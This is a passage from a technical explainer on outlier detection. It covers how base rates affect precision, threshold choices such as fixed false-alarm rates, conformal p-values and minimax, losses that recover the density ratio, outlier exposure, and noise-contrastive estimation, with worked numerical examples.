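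- On the sixth to sixteenth business days of the month, 10.5% had one and precision was 18.3%.

The precision formula gives 17.7% for the third set, while the average of the first two results is 95.5%. The 17.7% is more a check on the formula than a forecast, since Huang and colleagues used the detection rate from the third set itself. The perfect result on the first set was especially uninformative because every date in that set had an announcement, so the detector could not raise a false alarm.

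The proportion can also change which of two detectors is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images, and its main benchmark results favor an ensemble over a single detector. But if 1% of images are AI-generated, the single detector has a precision of 57% and the ensemble has 13%, because the ensemble's false-alarm rate is 9.4 times as high.

Many benchmarks also report AUPR, the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. For an uninformative score, precision at every threshold equals the share of outliers in the test set, so AUPR equals that share too. It is 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.9 on one that is 90% outliers. *OpenMIBOOD* warns that having many outliers raises AUPR when outliers are the positive class and lowers it when in-distribution inputs are the positive class. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution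 Detection* (2024) sets aside its own AUPR results on one large image collection because they depend so much on the size of each test subset. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that AUPR is not better than AUROC in general, though it is commonly recommended over AUROC when one class is rare.

A benchmark doesn't need to match the outlier proportion in deployment. If it reports both error rates at a stated threshold, a reader can compute the precision for any π. But very low false-alarm rates are hard to measure. At the equal-cost threshold for π = 0.01, a test set with 10,000 in-distribution inputs would produce only about five false alarms, too few for a reliable estimate.

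### Training at one proportion and using the model at another

Some models output a probability that an input is an outlier. That probability is right only for the proportion of outliers in the training data, which the developer may have chosen for convenience. If only the proportion changes, the correction is to add a constant to the log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(π_use/(1−π_use)) − log(π_train/(1−π_train))

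Suppose 20% of the training inputs were outliers, only 2% of the inputs in use are, and the model gives an input a 0.9 probability of being an outlier. The log-odds are 2.20. Adding the correction of −3.89 + 1.39 = −2.51 leaves −0.31, which is a probability of 0.42. The ratio gives the same answer. Odds of 9 to 1 at a training proportion of 20% mean that r = 9 × 4 = 36, and 36 × 2/98 gives odds of 0.73, or a probability of 0.42.

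The same constant applies to every input, so the ranking does not change. The correction can also be reversed to obtain a density ratio from a classifier's output. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to predict whether an AI agent will complete its task, then divide out the proportions of successes and failures in the training data.

Elkan's proof of an equivalent formula assumes that the densities within the two groups stay the same. If the outliers met in use come from a different density, no constant will correct the probabilities. The model's original probabilities must also be correct, which a good ranking doesn't guarantee. For example, a model trained on balanced data might double every log-odds in the running example. Its ranking would still be optimal, but at x = 3 it would give log-odds of 8 instead of 4. After the correction to π = 0.01,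 it would report a probability of 0.97 when the true one is 0.36. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, which treat an input's features as independent within each class, often behave like this, and he recommends finding their threshold empirically.

### Fixing the false-alarm rate when π is unknown

A developer who doesn't know π can try to estimate it, or choose a threshold that does not depend on it. The simplest such choice is to fix the false-alarm rate.

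*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the same two normal distributions as the running example. When outliers go from equally common to twice as common as in-distribution inputs, the equal-cost threshold falls from 1 to 0.65, which raises the false-alarm rate from 15.9% to 25.7%. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate stays at 1.645.

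They then classified posts about strikes on Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site where censors delete an unknown share of such posts. They most wanted to avoid missing posts about real strikes. Five standard classifiers, trained to minimise overall error, missed between 67% and 100% of these posts. With a threshold designed to keep the share missed below 20%, the same methods missed between 15% and 20%.

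In practice, the threshold has to be estimated from a finite sample. The obvious method is to score held-out in-distribution inputs and choose the threshold that 5% of them exceed. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets, again with N(0,1) and N(2,1). The true false-alarm rate was above 5% in about half of them.

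Their remedy is to use a slightly higher threshold. Sort the n held-out scores from lowest to highest and use the k-th as the threshold. The true false-alarm rate exceeds α only if this threshold is below the (1−α) quantile, the value that a share 1−α of in-distribution scores fall below. That requires at least k of the n held-out scores to be below the quantile, and each one is with probability 1−α. For continuous scores, therefore,

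P(false-alarm rate > α) = Σ_{j=k}^{n} C(n,j)(1−α)^j α^{n−j}

where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The developer picks the smallest k that brings this probability down to a tolerance δ. With ties among scores, the formula is an upper bound.

With n = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.05, k is 962 instead of the obvious method's 950. The false-alarm rate then averages 3.9%, and the detection rate in the running example falls from 64% to about 59%. Smaller samples reduce detection further. Even the highest held-out score is a safe threshold only if (1−α)^n ≤ δ, which here requires at least 59 inputs. With exactly 59, the detector catches about 39% of outliers on average. With fewer, Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold to infinity, so their method flags nothing.

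Conformal p-values offer a weaker guarantee at a lower price. As Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define it, the p-value of a new input is

(1 + number of held-out inputs that look at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

and the detector flags the input if this is at most α. If the new input is in-distribution, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 inputs, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α. But this is an average over all the held-out samples the developer might have drawn. For one particular sample of 1,000 and α = 0.05, the true false-alarm rate will usually be somewhere between 3.7% and 6.4%. Novello and colleagues confirmed this kind of variation with 53 separate samples of 10,000 house-number photographs. Bates and colleagues also construct p-values that are valid for all but a share δ of samples, though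 these can detect fewer outliers.

All these guarantees assume that the held-out inputs come from the same distribution as the in-distribution inputs encountered in use. They cover only the rate of false alarms and do not limit the share of flags that are false, which requires other methods. Tong and colleagues stress that no general guarantee about misses is possible without assumptions about the distributions.

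A fixed false-alarm rate can also produce far more errors than the best threshold. In the running example, with π = 0.01 and both kinds of error weighted equally, a 5% false-alarm rate leads to errors on 5.3% of inputs. The best threshold leads to errors on 0.95%, and never flagging anything leads to errors on 1%.

### Preparing for the worst proportion

A developer who can put a cost on each error has another option, the minimax threshold, which makes the highest possible expected cost as low as it can be. As π goes from 0 to 1, the expected cost of a fixed detector moves in a straight line from c_FA·A to c_miss·(1−D), so the worst case is whichever end is higher. Raising the threshold lowers the first end and raises the second. The worst case is therefore lowest when the two are equal:

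c_FA·A = c_miss·(1−D)

The line is then flat, so the expected cost is the same for every π. With equal costs in the running example, this happens at x = 1, where both error rates are 15.9%. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold moves to about x = 0.25, where the false-alarm rate is 40% and the miss rate is 4%.

Using the minimax threshold on the density ratio gives the lowest worst-case expected loss of any detector, whatever score the others use. This threshold also minimises expected loss at one particular outlier proportion, which is 50% in the example where both errors have equal loss and about 31% when a miss has ten times the loss of a false alarm. At that proportion, every other detector has at least as high an expected loss, so its worst case can't be lower.

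This protection increases the error rate when outliers are rare. At π = 0.01, with both kinds of error weighted equally, the minimax detector misjudges 15.9% of inputs, nearly 17 times the lowest possible share. Even a rough upper limit on π reduces the worst-case error. If the developer knows that at most 5% of inputs are outliers, the worst case is π = 0.05, and the best threshold for it is x = 2.47. The highest possible error then falls from 15.9% to 4.0%. Never flagging anything would be only slightly worse, misjudging at most 5%.

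The developer also has to know the miss rate to set the minimax threshold. Held-out in-distribution data can't provide it, so the developer needs either p_out itself or a sample of outliers like those the system will receive.

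## How does a classifier trained on in-distribution data against outliers recover the ratio?

A developer can use a sample of outliers to estimate the miss rate, and also to train a classifier that tells outliers from in-distribution inputs. The developer can then compute r(x) from the classifier's output, without a formula for either density.

### Minimising the log loss

Suppose a share π_train of the training inputs are outliers and the rest are in-distribution. The classifier outputs q(x), an estimate of the probability that x is an outlier. The log loss on one input is −log q(x) if the input is an outlier and −log(1−q(x)) if it is not. The expected loss is

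−π_train ∫ p_out(x) log q(x) dx − (1−π_train) ∫ p_in(x) log(1−q(x)) dx

Let m(x) = π_train·p_out(x) + (1−π_train)·p_in(x), the density of all training inputs, and let η(x) be the outliers' share of m(x). This η is the posterior outlier probability at the training proportion and has nothing to do with the coin in the Neyman–Pearson detector. The expected loss becomes

∫ m(x) · [−η(x) log q(x) − (1−η(x)) log(1−q(x))] dx

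With an unrestricted model, q can take any value at one x without changing at any other. The integral is therefore smallest when the bracket is smallest at every x. The derivative of the bracket with respect to q is

−η/q + (1−η)/(1−q)

The derivative is negative when q is below η and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is at q = η. The classifier that minimizes the population log loss therefore outputs the posterior probability that an input is an outlier, with the prior set by the proportion of outliers in the training data.

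In the running example with equal numbers of outliers and in-distribution inputs, η = 54.6/55.6 = 0.982 at x = 3. The bracket is 0.090 at q = 0.982, 0.145 at q = 0.9 and 0.125 at q = 0.999, so too little and too much confidence both raise the loss.

### From the probability back to the ratio

As in the earlier correction for a changed proportion, dividing the odds η/(1−η) by the training odds leaves the ratio:

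r(x) = [η(x)/(1−η(x))] · [(1−π_train)/π_train]

At x = 3 with balanced classes, the second factor is 1 and the first is 0.982/0.018 = 54.6, as it should be.

Logistic regression is sufficient for the running example. It assumes that the log-odds are a straight line ax + b, so the classifier only has to learn a and b, without estimating either density. With balanced classes, the exact values are a = 2 and b = −2.

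A straight line cannot fit log r(x) if the outliers have twice the standard deviation of the in-distribution data. In that case log r(x) = 0.375x² + 0.5x − 1.19, which rises again on the far left. At x = −6 the ratio is about 11,000, but a line with a positive slope gives that input one of the lowest outlier scores. The derivation above assumed an unrestricted model. A flexible neural network comes closer to that, though it still has to learn from finite data.

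When the inputs are simple, the training set can be small. Sadhuka and colleagues spot failing AI agents with classifiers whose only inputs are the scores that a separate verifier model gives to the agent's steps. Logistic regression on a few hundred labelled runs was enough to estimate a useful ratio at each step.

### Losses that recover the ratio and losses that recover one threshold

Losses other than log loss also work. The expected squared loss at x is η(1−q)² + (1−η)q², whose derivative is 2(q−η), so the minimum is again at q = η. A loss is called strictly proper if only the true probability minimises its expected value. Other losses apply to a score v that can be any real number, and for some of them a fixed formula converts the optimal score into the true probability. The exponential loss, which the boosting algorithm AdaBoost uses, is e^(−v) for outliers and e^v for in-distribution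 inputs. Its optimum is half the log-odds, so e^(2v) gives the odds.

With the hinge loss of support vector machines, the optimal v depends only on whether η is above or below one half. The loss is max(0, 1−v) for outliers and max(0, 1+v) for in-distribution inputs. Between v = −1 and v = 1 its expected value is 1 + (1−2η)v, a straight line in v, so the minimum lies at one end. The optimum is 1 where η exceeds one half and −1 where it is below. The same is true of the optimal decision under the 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes: it depends only on which side of one half η falls.

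With balanced classes, the population optima in the running example are as follows.

| Loss | Population optimum | At x = 2 | At x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | η | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Squared | η | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Exponential | ½ log(η/(1−η)) | 1 | 2 |
| Squared hinge | 2η − 1 | 0.762 | 0.964 |
| Hinge | 1 or −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0–1 | flag or pass | flag | flag |

The ratio r(x) is 7.4 at x = 2 and 54.6 at x = 3, but the hinge and 0–1 optima each take the same value at both inputs. Used as a score, the hinge optimum has an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.921 for the ratio. Squaring the hinge loss restores the full ranking. A support vector machine trained on finite data gives graded scores, but the hinge loss does not force them to follow r(x).

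### Classifying against a reference distribution

A single threshold may be all the developer needs, and weighting the two samples can put it at any value of the ratio. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, start from data whose density relative to some reference distribution is h(x). They define an input as anomalous if h(x) is at most a chosen level ρ. To find the normal region, they give the data a total weight of 1/(1+ρ) and the reference sample a total weight of ρ/(1+ρ), and then train a classifier to separate the two. With the fewest weighted errors, an input counts as normal where

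h(x)/(1+ρ) > ρ/(1+ρ)

or simply h(x) > ρ.

If the reference distribution is p_out, then h = p_in/p_out = 1/r, and the region h > ρ is the region r < 1/ρ. In the running example, the best detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags inputs with r > 3.63, so ρ = 0.275. The weights are 0.784 for in-distribution inputs and 0.216 for outliers, and the boundary of the best classifier lies at x = 1.645. A developer who later wants a 1% false-alarm rate must train a second classifier with new weights, whereas a classifier trained with log loss needs only a new threshold.

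The reference inputs can be artificial. Practitioners had long trained classifiers against artificial anomalies, and Steinwart and colleagues showed that this is justified when the anomalies are drawn from the reference distribution and the classifier uses the right weights. The reference distribution is then part of the definition of an anomaly. If it is uniform, the anomalies are the inputs with low density, and which inputs those are depends on the measurement scale, as described earlier.

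The same argument provides a way to compare detectors by their weighted classification error, which requires only held-out data and the reference distribution, not labelled anomalies. Steinwart and colleagues prove that this error approaches its minimum if and only if the reference probability of the region where the detector disagrees with the true level set approaches zero. That probability is the usual measure of a detector's performance, but nobody can compute it because the true set is unknown. A detector can have a low classification error and still miss real outliers that are rare under the reference distribution.

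### Fitting the ratio directly

A classifier estimates a probability first and converts it into a ratio afterwards. Other methods fit a function s(x) to the ratio itself. Squared error is the simplest case, because the unknown ratio drops out of it:

½ ∫ (s(x) − r(x))² p_in(x) dx = ½ ∫ s(x)² p_in(x) dx − ∫ s(x) p_out(x) dx + constant

The middle term uses r(x)·p_in(x) = p_out(x). A developer can estimate both integrals on the right by averaging over samples, one over in-distribution inputs and the other over outliers. In *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama build s from up to 100 bell-shaped functions. The faster of their two versions finds the weights of these functions by solving a single system of linear equations.

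The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) instead fits the ratio by maximum likelihood. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* for cases where the training data and the data met in use follow different distributions. Here, it treats s(x)·p_in(x) as a candidate for the outlier density p_out. A density must integrate to one, so s must average one over in-distribution inputs. Among the functions that meet this condition, KLIEP picks the one with the highest average log s(x) over the outliers. This choice maximizes the likelihood of the outliers because the unknown p_in adds the same amount to every candidate's log-likelihood.

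Estimating each density separately and then dividing is much harder than estimating the ratio directly. Kanamori and colleagues compared the approaches in up to 20 dimensions, using two normal distributions whose centres differ by one unit in the first dimension only. The error of the divided density estimates rose sharply with the number of dimensions, while the direct methods (KLIEP, least squares and logistic regression) had much smaller errors. The log ratio is x₁ − ½ in any number of dimensions, where x₁ is the first coordinate. In 20 dimensions, a density model also has to describe the other 19, although they cancel in the ratio.

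They also ran an early test of direct fitting for outlier detection, using twelve standard datasets. Each dataset had one sample of regular inputs and a second sample that mixed regular inputs with a few irregular ones. They put the regular sample's density in the numerator, so irregular inputs got low values. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) later used the same score.

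 Kanamori and colleagues reported these results:

| Method | Mean AUROC over twelve datasets |
|---|---|
| KLIEP | 0.685 |
| Least squares | 0.661 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.629 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.623 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.596 |
| Logistic regression | 0.530 |

KLIEP took nearly twelve times as long as least squares. Logistic regression had the best AUROC of all the methods on one dataset, 0.833, but on another it reached only 0.161, where least squares reached 0.905. A score of 0.161 means that the ranking was mostly backwards. The population optima of the log loss and least squares both rank inputs by the ratio, so the failure has to come from the small samples, the model or its tuning, rather than from the log loss.

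### How the losses differ when the model is imperfect

Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, showed that fitting the density ratio directly and training a classifier belong to one family of methods. KLIEP and least squares, which fit the ratio directly, both amount to using a proper loss to train a classifier that outputs the odds instead of the probability, and the odds equal the density ratio when the classes are balanced.

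They also addressed a worry about the conversion from probability to ratio, which magnifies errors near one. At x = 3, an output of 0.99 instead of 0.982 turns a ratio of 54.6 into 99. To measure such errors, take a convex function G and define

B(a, b) = G(a) − G(b) − G′(b)(a−b)

This is the height of the curve at a above its tangent at b, and for a strictly convex G it is zero only when a = b. Mathematicians call it a Bregman divergence. For balanced classes and essentially any strictly proper loss, Menon and Ong prove that

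expected loss − lowest possible expected loss = ½ · average of B(r(x), r̂(x)) over in-distribution inputs

where r̂(x) is the estimated ratio. Lowering the loss therefore brings the estimated ratio closer to the true one in a definite sense, even before it reaches the optimum. The loss determines G. For log loss, G(z) = z log z − (1+z) log(1+z), and for least-squares fitting B is half the squared error.

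The second derivative of G shows how heavily a loss weighs small errors at each value z of the ratio. For log loss it is 1/(z(1+z)), which falls quickly as z grows. The next table compares the weight on errors at r = 54.6 with the weight at r = 1. The last column makes the same comparison for percentage errors, for which the weight is multiplied by z².

| Loss | Absolute errors | Percentage errors |
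|---|---|---|
| Squared loss on the probability | 1/21,500 | 0.14 |
| Log | 1/1,500 | 2.0 |
| Exponential | 1/400 | 7.4 |
| KLIEP | 1/55 | 55 |
| Least squares on the ratio | 1 | 3,000 |

Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, argues that common losses favour accuracy at small ratios, although many applications depend on large ones. He works out which losses produce a given error measure and uses the result to design losses that favour accuracy at large ratios. On 484 tasks of adapting a model to new data, his losses improved average accuracy on two of three datasets with one selection method and on all three with another.

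None of those tasks was outlier detection, where the case is weaker. A detector needs to rank inputs correctly, and an error of 5 in r matters much more to the ranking at r = 1 than at r = 54.6. Percentage error is a better guide, and by that measure log loss gives large ratios slightly more weight than small ones. Least squares gives large ratios far more weight. In the running example, half of the average of r² over in-distribution inputs comes from inputs above x = 4, where only about three in 100,000 in-distribution inputs lie. Still, Menon and Ong suggest least squares for tasks in which only the top of the ranking matters, as when false alarms must be very rare.

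### Detectors with the same population optimum

Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the population optima of several other detectors and compared their rankings with that of the two-way classifier.

One approach fits a density model to each of the two samples and divides the results. If both models are exact, the score is the ratio itself, so it ranks inputs as the classifier's output does. In the notation of Bitterwolf and colleagues, the classifier's probability that x is in-distribution is p(x|i)/(p(x|i) + λp(x|o)), where i and o stand for in and out and λ is the ratio of outliers to in-distribution inputs in training. (The main text of their paper misprints the denominator of this formula in Lemma 2 as p(x|o) + λp(x|o), but the appendix has it right.)

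Another approach adds the outliers to an ordinary K-class classifier as an extra background class, K+1. The multiclass log loss is also proper, so the optimal probability of the background class is η(x), as it is for the two-way classifier.

Energy-based training uses a property of the classifier's raw outputs, one number f_k(x) per class. Adding the same constant to all of them leaves the class probabilities unchanged but shifts the energy,

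E(x) = −log Σ_k e^(f_k(x))

The energy can therefore carry an outlier score without disturbing the classification. Training penalises in-distribution inputs whose energy is above a level m_in and outliers whose energy is below a higher level m_out. Between the two levels, the expected penalty at x is proportional to

(1−η)(E − m_in)² + η(m_out − E)²

and the minimum is at E = (1−η)·m_in + η·m_out. The best energy rises in a straight line with η, so it too ranks inputs by r(x).

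These results concern the optimum, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that a method may approach it arbitrarily slowly. Two detectors with the same optimum can therefore perform differently after training.

### Why outlier exposure ranks inputs differently

Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, trains an ordinary classifier on labelled in-distribution inputs, with no separate output for outliers. It adds a second loss term, the confidence loss, that pushes the classifier's prediction on outliers towards equal probabilities for all K classes. The detector then flags inputs whose highest class probability is low.

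At a given x, a share 1−η of the training weight has real class labels as its target, and a share η has the uniform target 1/K. The log loss is smallest when the prediction equals the average target, so the optimal probability of class y is

(1−η)·P(y | x, in-distribution) + η/K

The highest class probability therefore depends on both η and how clearly the input belongs to one class. The following example uses K = 10 and three inputs, with η computed for equal training weights.

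| Input | r | η | Top class probability if in-distribution | Top class probability after outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

A and B have the same ratio, but B looks far more suspicious because it could belong to either of two classes. B even looks more suspicious than C, although C's ratio is four times as high. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ranking cannot be optimal for detecting the outliers used in training.

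A classifier with a background class has the same problem if the developer uses the highest probability among the K real classes as the score. The scores for A, B and C are then 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5, which again makes B the most suspicious. This results only from the choice of output, since the model and its training are the same as before.

Bitterwolf and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin, and half of its training photographs show the side that is identical in every country. The best prediction for those photographs is 1/K for each country. If the training outliers are poker chips, the best prediction for them is also 1/K, so a classifier trained with outlier exposure cannot tell a poker chip from the common side of a coin. A two-way classifier would easily tell them apart. The background-class score that fails on A,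 B and C also works here, because it is 1/K for the coin and close to zero for the chip.

Including class confidence in the score can also help, because it comes from the in-distribution labels and depends less on which outliers the developer chose for training. The ratio is the best score only against the p_out that produced those outliers. When the real outliers are unknown, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the background-class score just described, which multiplies the ratio by class confidence, as the safest choice.

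### Unknown objects on the road

A segmentation model in a self-driving car assigns each pixel of a camera image to a known class such as road or car, even when the pixel shows an unfamiliar obstacle. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) estimates the density ratio across the image to look for such obstacles.

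One method creates outliers by cutting objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and pasting them at random places into street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. A pretrained vision model, left unchanged, turns each patch of 14 × 14 pixels into 1,024 numbers. A small classifier learns to separate the patches of pasted objects from the rest, and its odds serve as the estimated ratio. This is the ratio of the densities of those 1,024 numbers, not of the images, so it can use only the differences that the vision model preserves. The choice of layer therefore mattered, and layers 16 and 21 of the model's 24 gave better results than the early layers or the last one.

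With ordinary log loss, Hölle and colleagues found that the classifier was overconfident about patches unlike anything in training. Their alternative outputs two non-negative amounts of evidence, e_out and e_in, and estimates the ratio as

(1 + e_out)/(1 + e_in)

When there is little evidence for either class, the estimated ratio stays near 1. The loss is still mainly log loss on the resulting probability, but it adds a penalty on evidence for the wrong class, so the population optimum is no longer guaranteed to be the exact ratio.

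They tested both versions on five sets of road images. The false-alarm figures below are the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the detector catches 95% of outlier pixels.

| | Log loss | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, average of five sets | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Average precision, average of five sets | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| False alarms, lost cargo and similar obstacles | 6.6% | 1.2% |

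The largest gain came on real obstacles such as boxes and pallets, which differ considerably from the pasted objects. Both versions used the same features and training images, so the comparison isolates the effect of changing the output and the loss. The comparison with other systems is less clear, because most have results on only some of the five sets. Hölle and colleagues report the lowest average false-alarm rate of any method. But on the four sets with results for UNO, an earlier detector trained on more data, UNO averages 2.4% and their method averages 2.8%.

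They also illustrate overconfidence with two normal distributions, centred at −0.4 and 0.4, and criticise the log-loss classifier for being confident far from the training data. That confidence is correct here, because the log ratio is 0.8x, so at x = 6 the ratio is about 120 and the outlier probability is 0.99. Making the classifier more cautious there would move it away from the best answer for the two distributions it was trained on. Caution helps on the road because the pasted objects used in training are only stand-ins for the obstacles a car will meet.

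## How does noise-contrastive estimation recover the ratio, and when does learning it fail?

A classifier trained on two samples recovers the ratio of their densities but neither density. If the developer draws the second sample from a density with a known formula, the ratio also yields p_in, which the developer can then compare with any other density. *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) proposed this way of fitting a density, and *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) analyzed its accuracy.

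### Fitting a density by classifying against noise

Many flexible models give each input a positive number f(x) that is only proportional to a density. To turn f into a density, one has to divide it by its integral over all possible inputs, and for images nobody can compute that integral. Gutmann and Hyvärinen instead treat the missing constant as one more parameter, c:

log p_θ(x) = log f(x) + c

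Here θ consists of c and the parameters of f. Maximum likelihood cannot learn c, because raising c raises the likelihood of every training input without limit.

The developer now generates ν noise samples for every in-distribution input, from a density p_noise that is easy to sample and to evaluate. A classifier has to tell the two apart, and its log-odds that x is a real input are

G(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_noise(x) − log ν

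With h(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−G(x))) for the corresponding probability, training maximises

J(θ) = E_in[log h(X)] + ν·E_noise[log(1 − h(X))]

where the subscripts show which distribution X comes from. This is the log loss with its sign reversed, so by the earlier derivation the best log-odds are log p_in(x) − log p_noise(x) − log ν. The last two terms also appear in G, so p_θ must equal p_in. The argument requires a model flexible enough to represent p_in, and noise that can occur wherever real inputs can. Noise on the negative half of the line says nothing about a density on the positive half.

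Nothing in J forces p_θ to integrate to one, yet at the optimum it does. The derivative of J with respect to c shows why:

dJ/dc = ∫ [νp_noise(x) / (p_θ(x) + νp_noise(x))] · (p_in(x) − p_θ(x)) dx

Suppose f has the right shape but c is too large, so that p_θ is above p_in everywhere. The integral is then negative, and lowering c improves J. If c is too small, the integral is positive, and raising c improves J. Raising c increases h for both real inputs and noise, and the second term of J penalises the increase for noise. For example, let the noise have the same distribution as the data, with ν = 1 and the right shape for f. At the correct c, h is one half everywhere and J = −1.386. If c is too large by 1, h is 0.731 everywhere and J falls to −1.627, even though the log-likelihood of every real input is higher by 1.

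### The running example with an unknown constant

Suppose the developer knows that p_in is a bell curve centred at zero, but knows neither its width nor its constant. Gutmann, in *NCE and its Generalizations*, uses the same model as an illustration: log p_θ(x) = −θ₁x²/2 + c. Let the noise be N(2,1), which is also the outlier density of the running example, with ν = 10. Substituting both into G gives

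G(x) = (1 − θ₁)x²/2 − 2x + 2 + (c + 0.919) − log 10

where 0.919 is ½ log(2π), from the known constant of the noise density. With unlimited data the classifier learns G(x) = −2x − 0.303. There is no x² term, so θ₁ = 1. Adding back log 10 = 2.303 leaves 2 − 2x, so c = −0.919, which is the correct constant for N(0,1). At x = 0 the learned ratio of data to noise is e² = 7.39 and the noise density is 0.054, and their product is 0.399, the true value of p_in(0).

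Because the noise here is the outlier distribution, the developer could have used the classifier's negated log-odds as the score without recovering p_in. They equal 2x + 0.303, which is log r(x) = 2x − 2 plus the constant log ν, and adding a constant doesn't change the ranking. Recovering p_in is useful when the outliers of interest change. If the developer later expects outliers from N(−3,1), the new log-ratio is −3x − 4.5, and the density ratio at x = −3 is 90, compared with 0.0003 for the old outliers. The developer doesn't need a new classifier, but the accuracy at x = −3 depends on the assumed shape of the model, because only about three in ten million noise samples from N(2,1) fall below −3.

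### How much noise, and what kind

The error from finite samples depends on ν and on the noise density. Gutmann and Hyvärinen show that if the noise has the same distribution as the data and the model needs no learned constant, the mean squared error of the parameters for large samples is 1 + 1/ν times that of maximum likelihood. This factor is 2 at ν = 1 and 1.1 at ν = 10. As ν grows, the factor approaches 1 for any noise density that covers the data.

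They checked this on simulated mixtures of four independent signals, with normally distributed noise. Raising ν from 1 to 10 cut the error by 53%, and raising it to 100 cut it by another 18%. Learning the constant made almost no difference to the estimates of the other parameters. Higher-dimensional data requires more noise. In up to 80 dimensions, setting ν between half the number of dimensions and the full number kept the error at about two to four times that of maximum likelihood with a known constant. They recommend a noise density that resembles the data in some respect, such as its covariances, because a classifier can separate very different noise without learning much about the data.

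This advice might suggest that the data distribution itself would be the ideal noise. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, showed that it isn't. They fix the total number of samples, real and artificial together, and look for the noise that minimises the error. When nearly all samples are noise, the best noise density for a single parameter is proportional to

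p_in(x) · |d log p_θ(x)/dθ|

This puts noise where real inputs are common and the density is sensitive to the parameter. For the mean of N(0,1), this sensitivity is |x|, so the best noise density peaks at −1 and 1 and is zero at x = 0, where a small change in the mean barely changes the data density. If the noise must also be normal and makes up half of the samples, the best noise for estimating a variance has 3.84 times the variance of the data. Using half noise is optimal when noise and data have the same distribution, but the best share was generally lower in the other cases that Chehab and colleagues tried.

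The error formula gives the rough size of the estimation error in the running example. The simplest task is to estimate only the mean of p_in = N(0,1) when half of the samples are noise.

| Noise | Mean squared error, relative to noise from p_in |
|---|---|
| N(0,1) | 1.00 |
| N(1,1) | 0.95 |
| N(2,1) | 1.00 |
| N(4,1) | 3.2 |
| The two-peaked density above | 0.78 |

Chehab and colleagues derived the two-peaked density for the case in which nearly all samples are noise, but it still cuts the error by about a fifth when only half of them are. Noise that is too far from the data raises the error by much more than a fifth. The two-peaked density is awkward to use because its formula contains the density that the developer is trying to estimate. When real inputs are scarce and noise is very easy to generate, fixing the total number of samples is the wrong constraint anyway, and the older advice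 to generate as much noise as the computer can process seems better.

### When the samples barely overlap

Drawing the noise from N(4,1) triples the error, but noise-contrastive estimation still works. It fails when the noise is further from the data. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. A classifier can be almost perfectly accurate while its estimate of the density ratio is far off.

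Rhodes and colleagues measure the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio over inputs from the distribution in the numerator. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and centres d apart, the divergence is d²/2, which is 2 nats in the running example (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). They found that estimates usually fail above about 20 nats, which corresponds to d = 6.3. In high dimensions, gaps of hundreds of nats are common. The 20-nat limit is a rule of thumb, since estimation also failed in their own illustration, a very narrow bell curve against a wide one, where the divergence is only about 13 nats. The model had the right form and a single unknown parameter, but 10,000 samples from each side still gave a poor estimate. Multiplying the sample size by a constant factor lowered the error by only a constant amount.

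Learning the ratio fails if the outliers of the running example move to N(10,1), which makes the log-ratio 10x − 50. Among 10,000 inputs of each kind, the largest in-distribution input will be near 4 and the smallest outlier near 6, so any rising line that crosses zero between them classifies every input correctly. Making such a line steeper always lowers the log loss on this sample, so no slope is best. The learned slope then depends on when training stops or how strongly the developer penalises large weights.

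Suppose training stops when the estimated log ratio is 5x − 25, which has half the correct slope. The expected log loss is then below four in a million per input, so further training can barely reduce it. But at x = 10 the estimated ratio is e²⁵, while the true ratio is e⁵⁰.

### Wrong values and wrong rankings

This error is harmless for detecting outliers from N(10,1). Both lines rise with x, so they rank all inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC. They also give the same detector when the threshold is set on held-out in-distribution scores.

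The error does matter for probabilities. At x = 6, the true log-ratio is 10 and the estimate is 5. If one input in a thousand is an outlier, the posterior probability that an input at x = 6 is an outlier is 0.96, but the estimated ratio gives 0.13.

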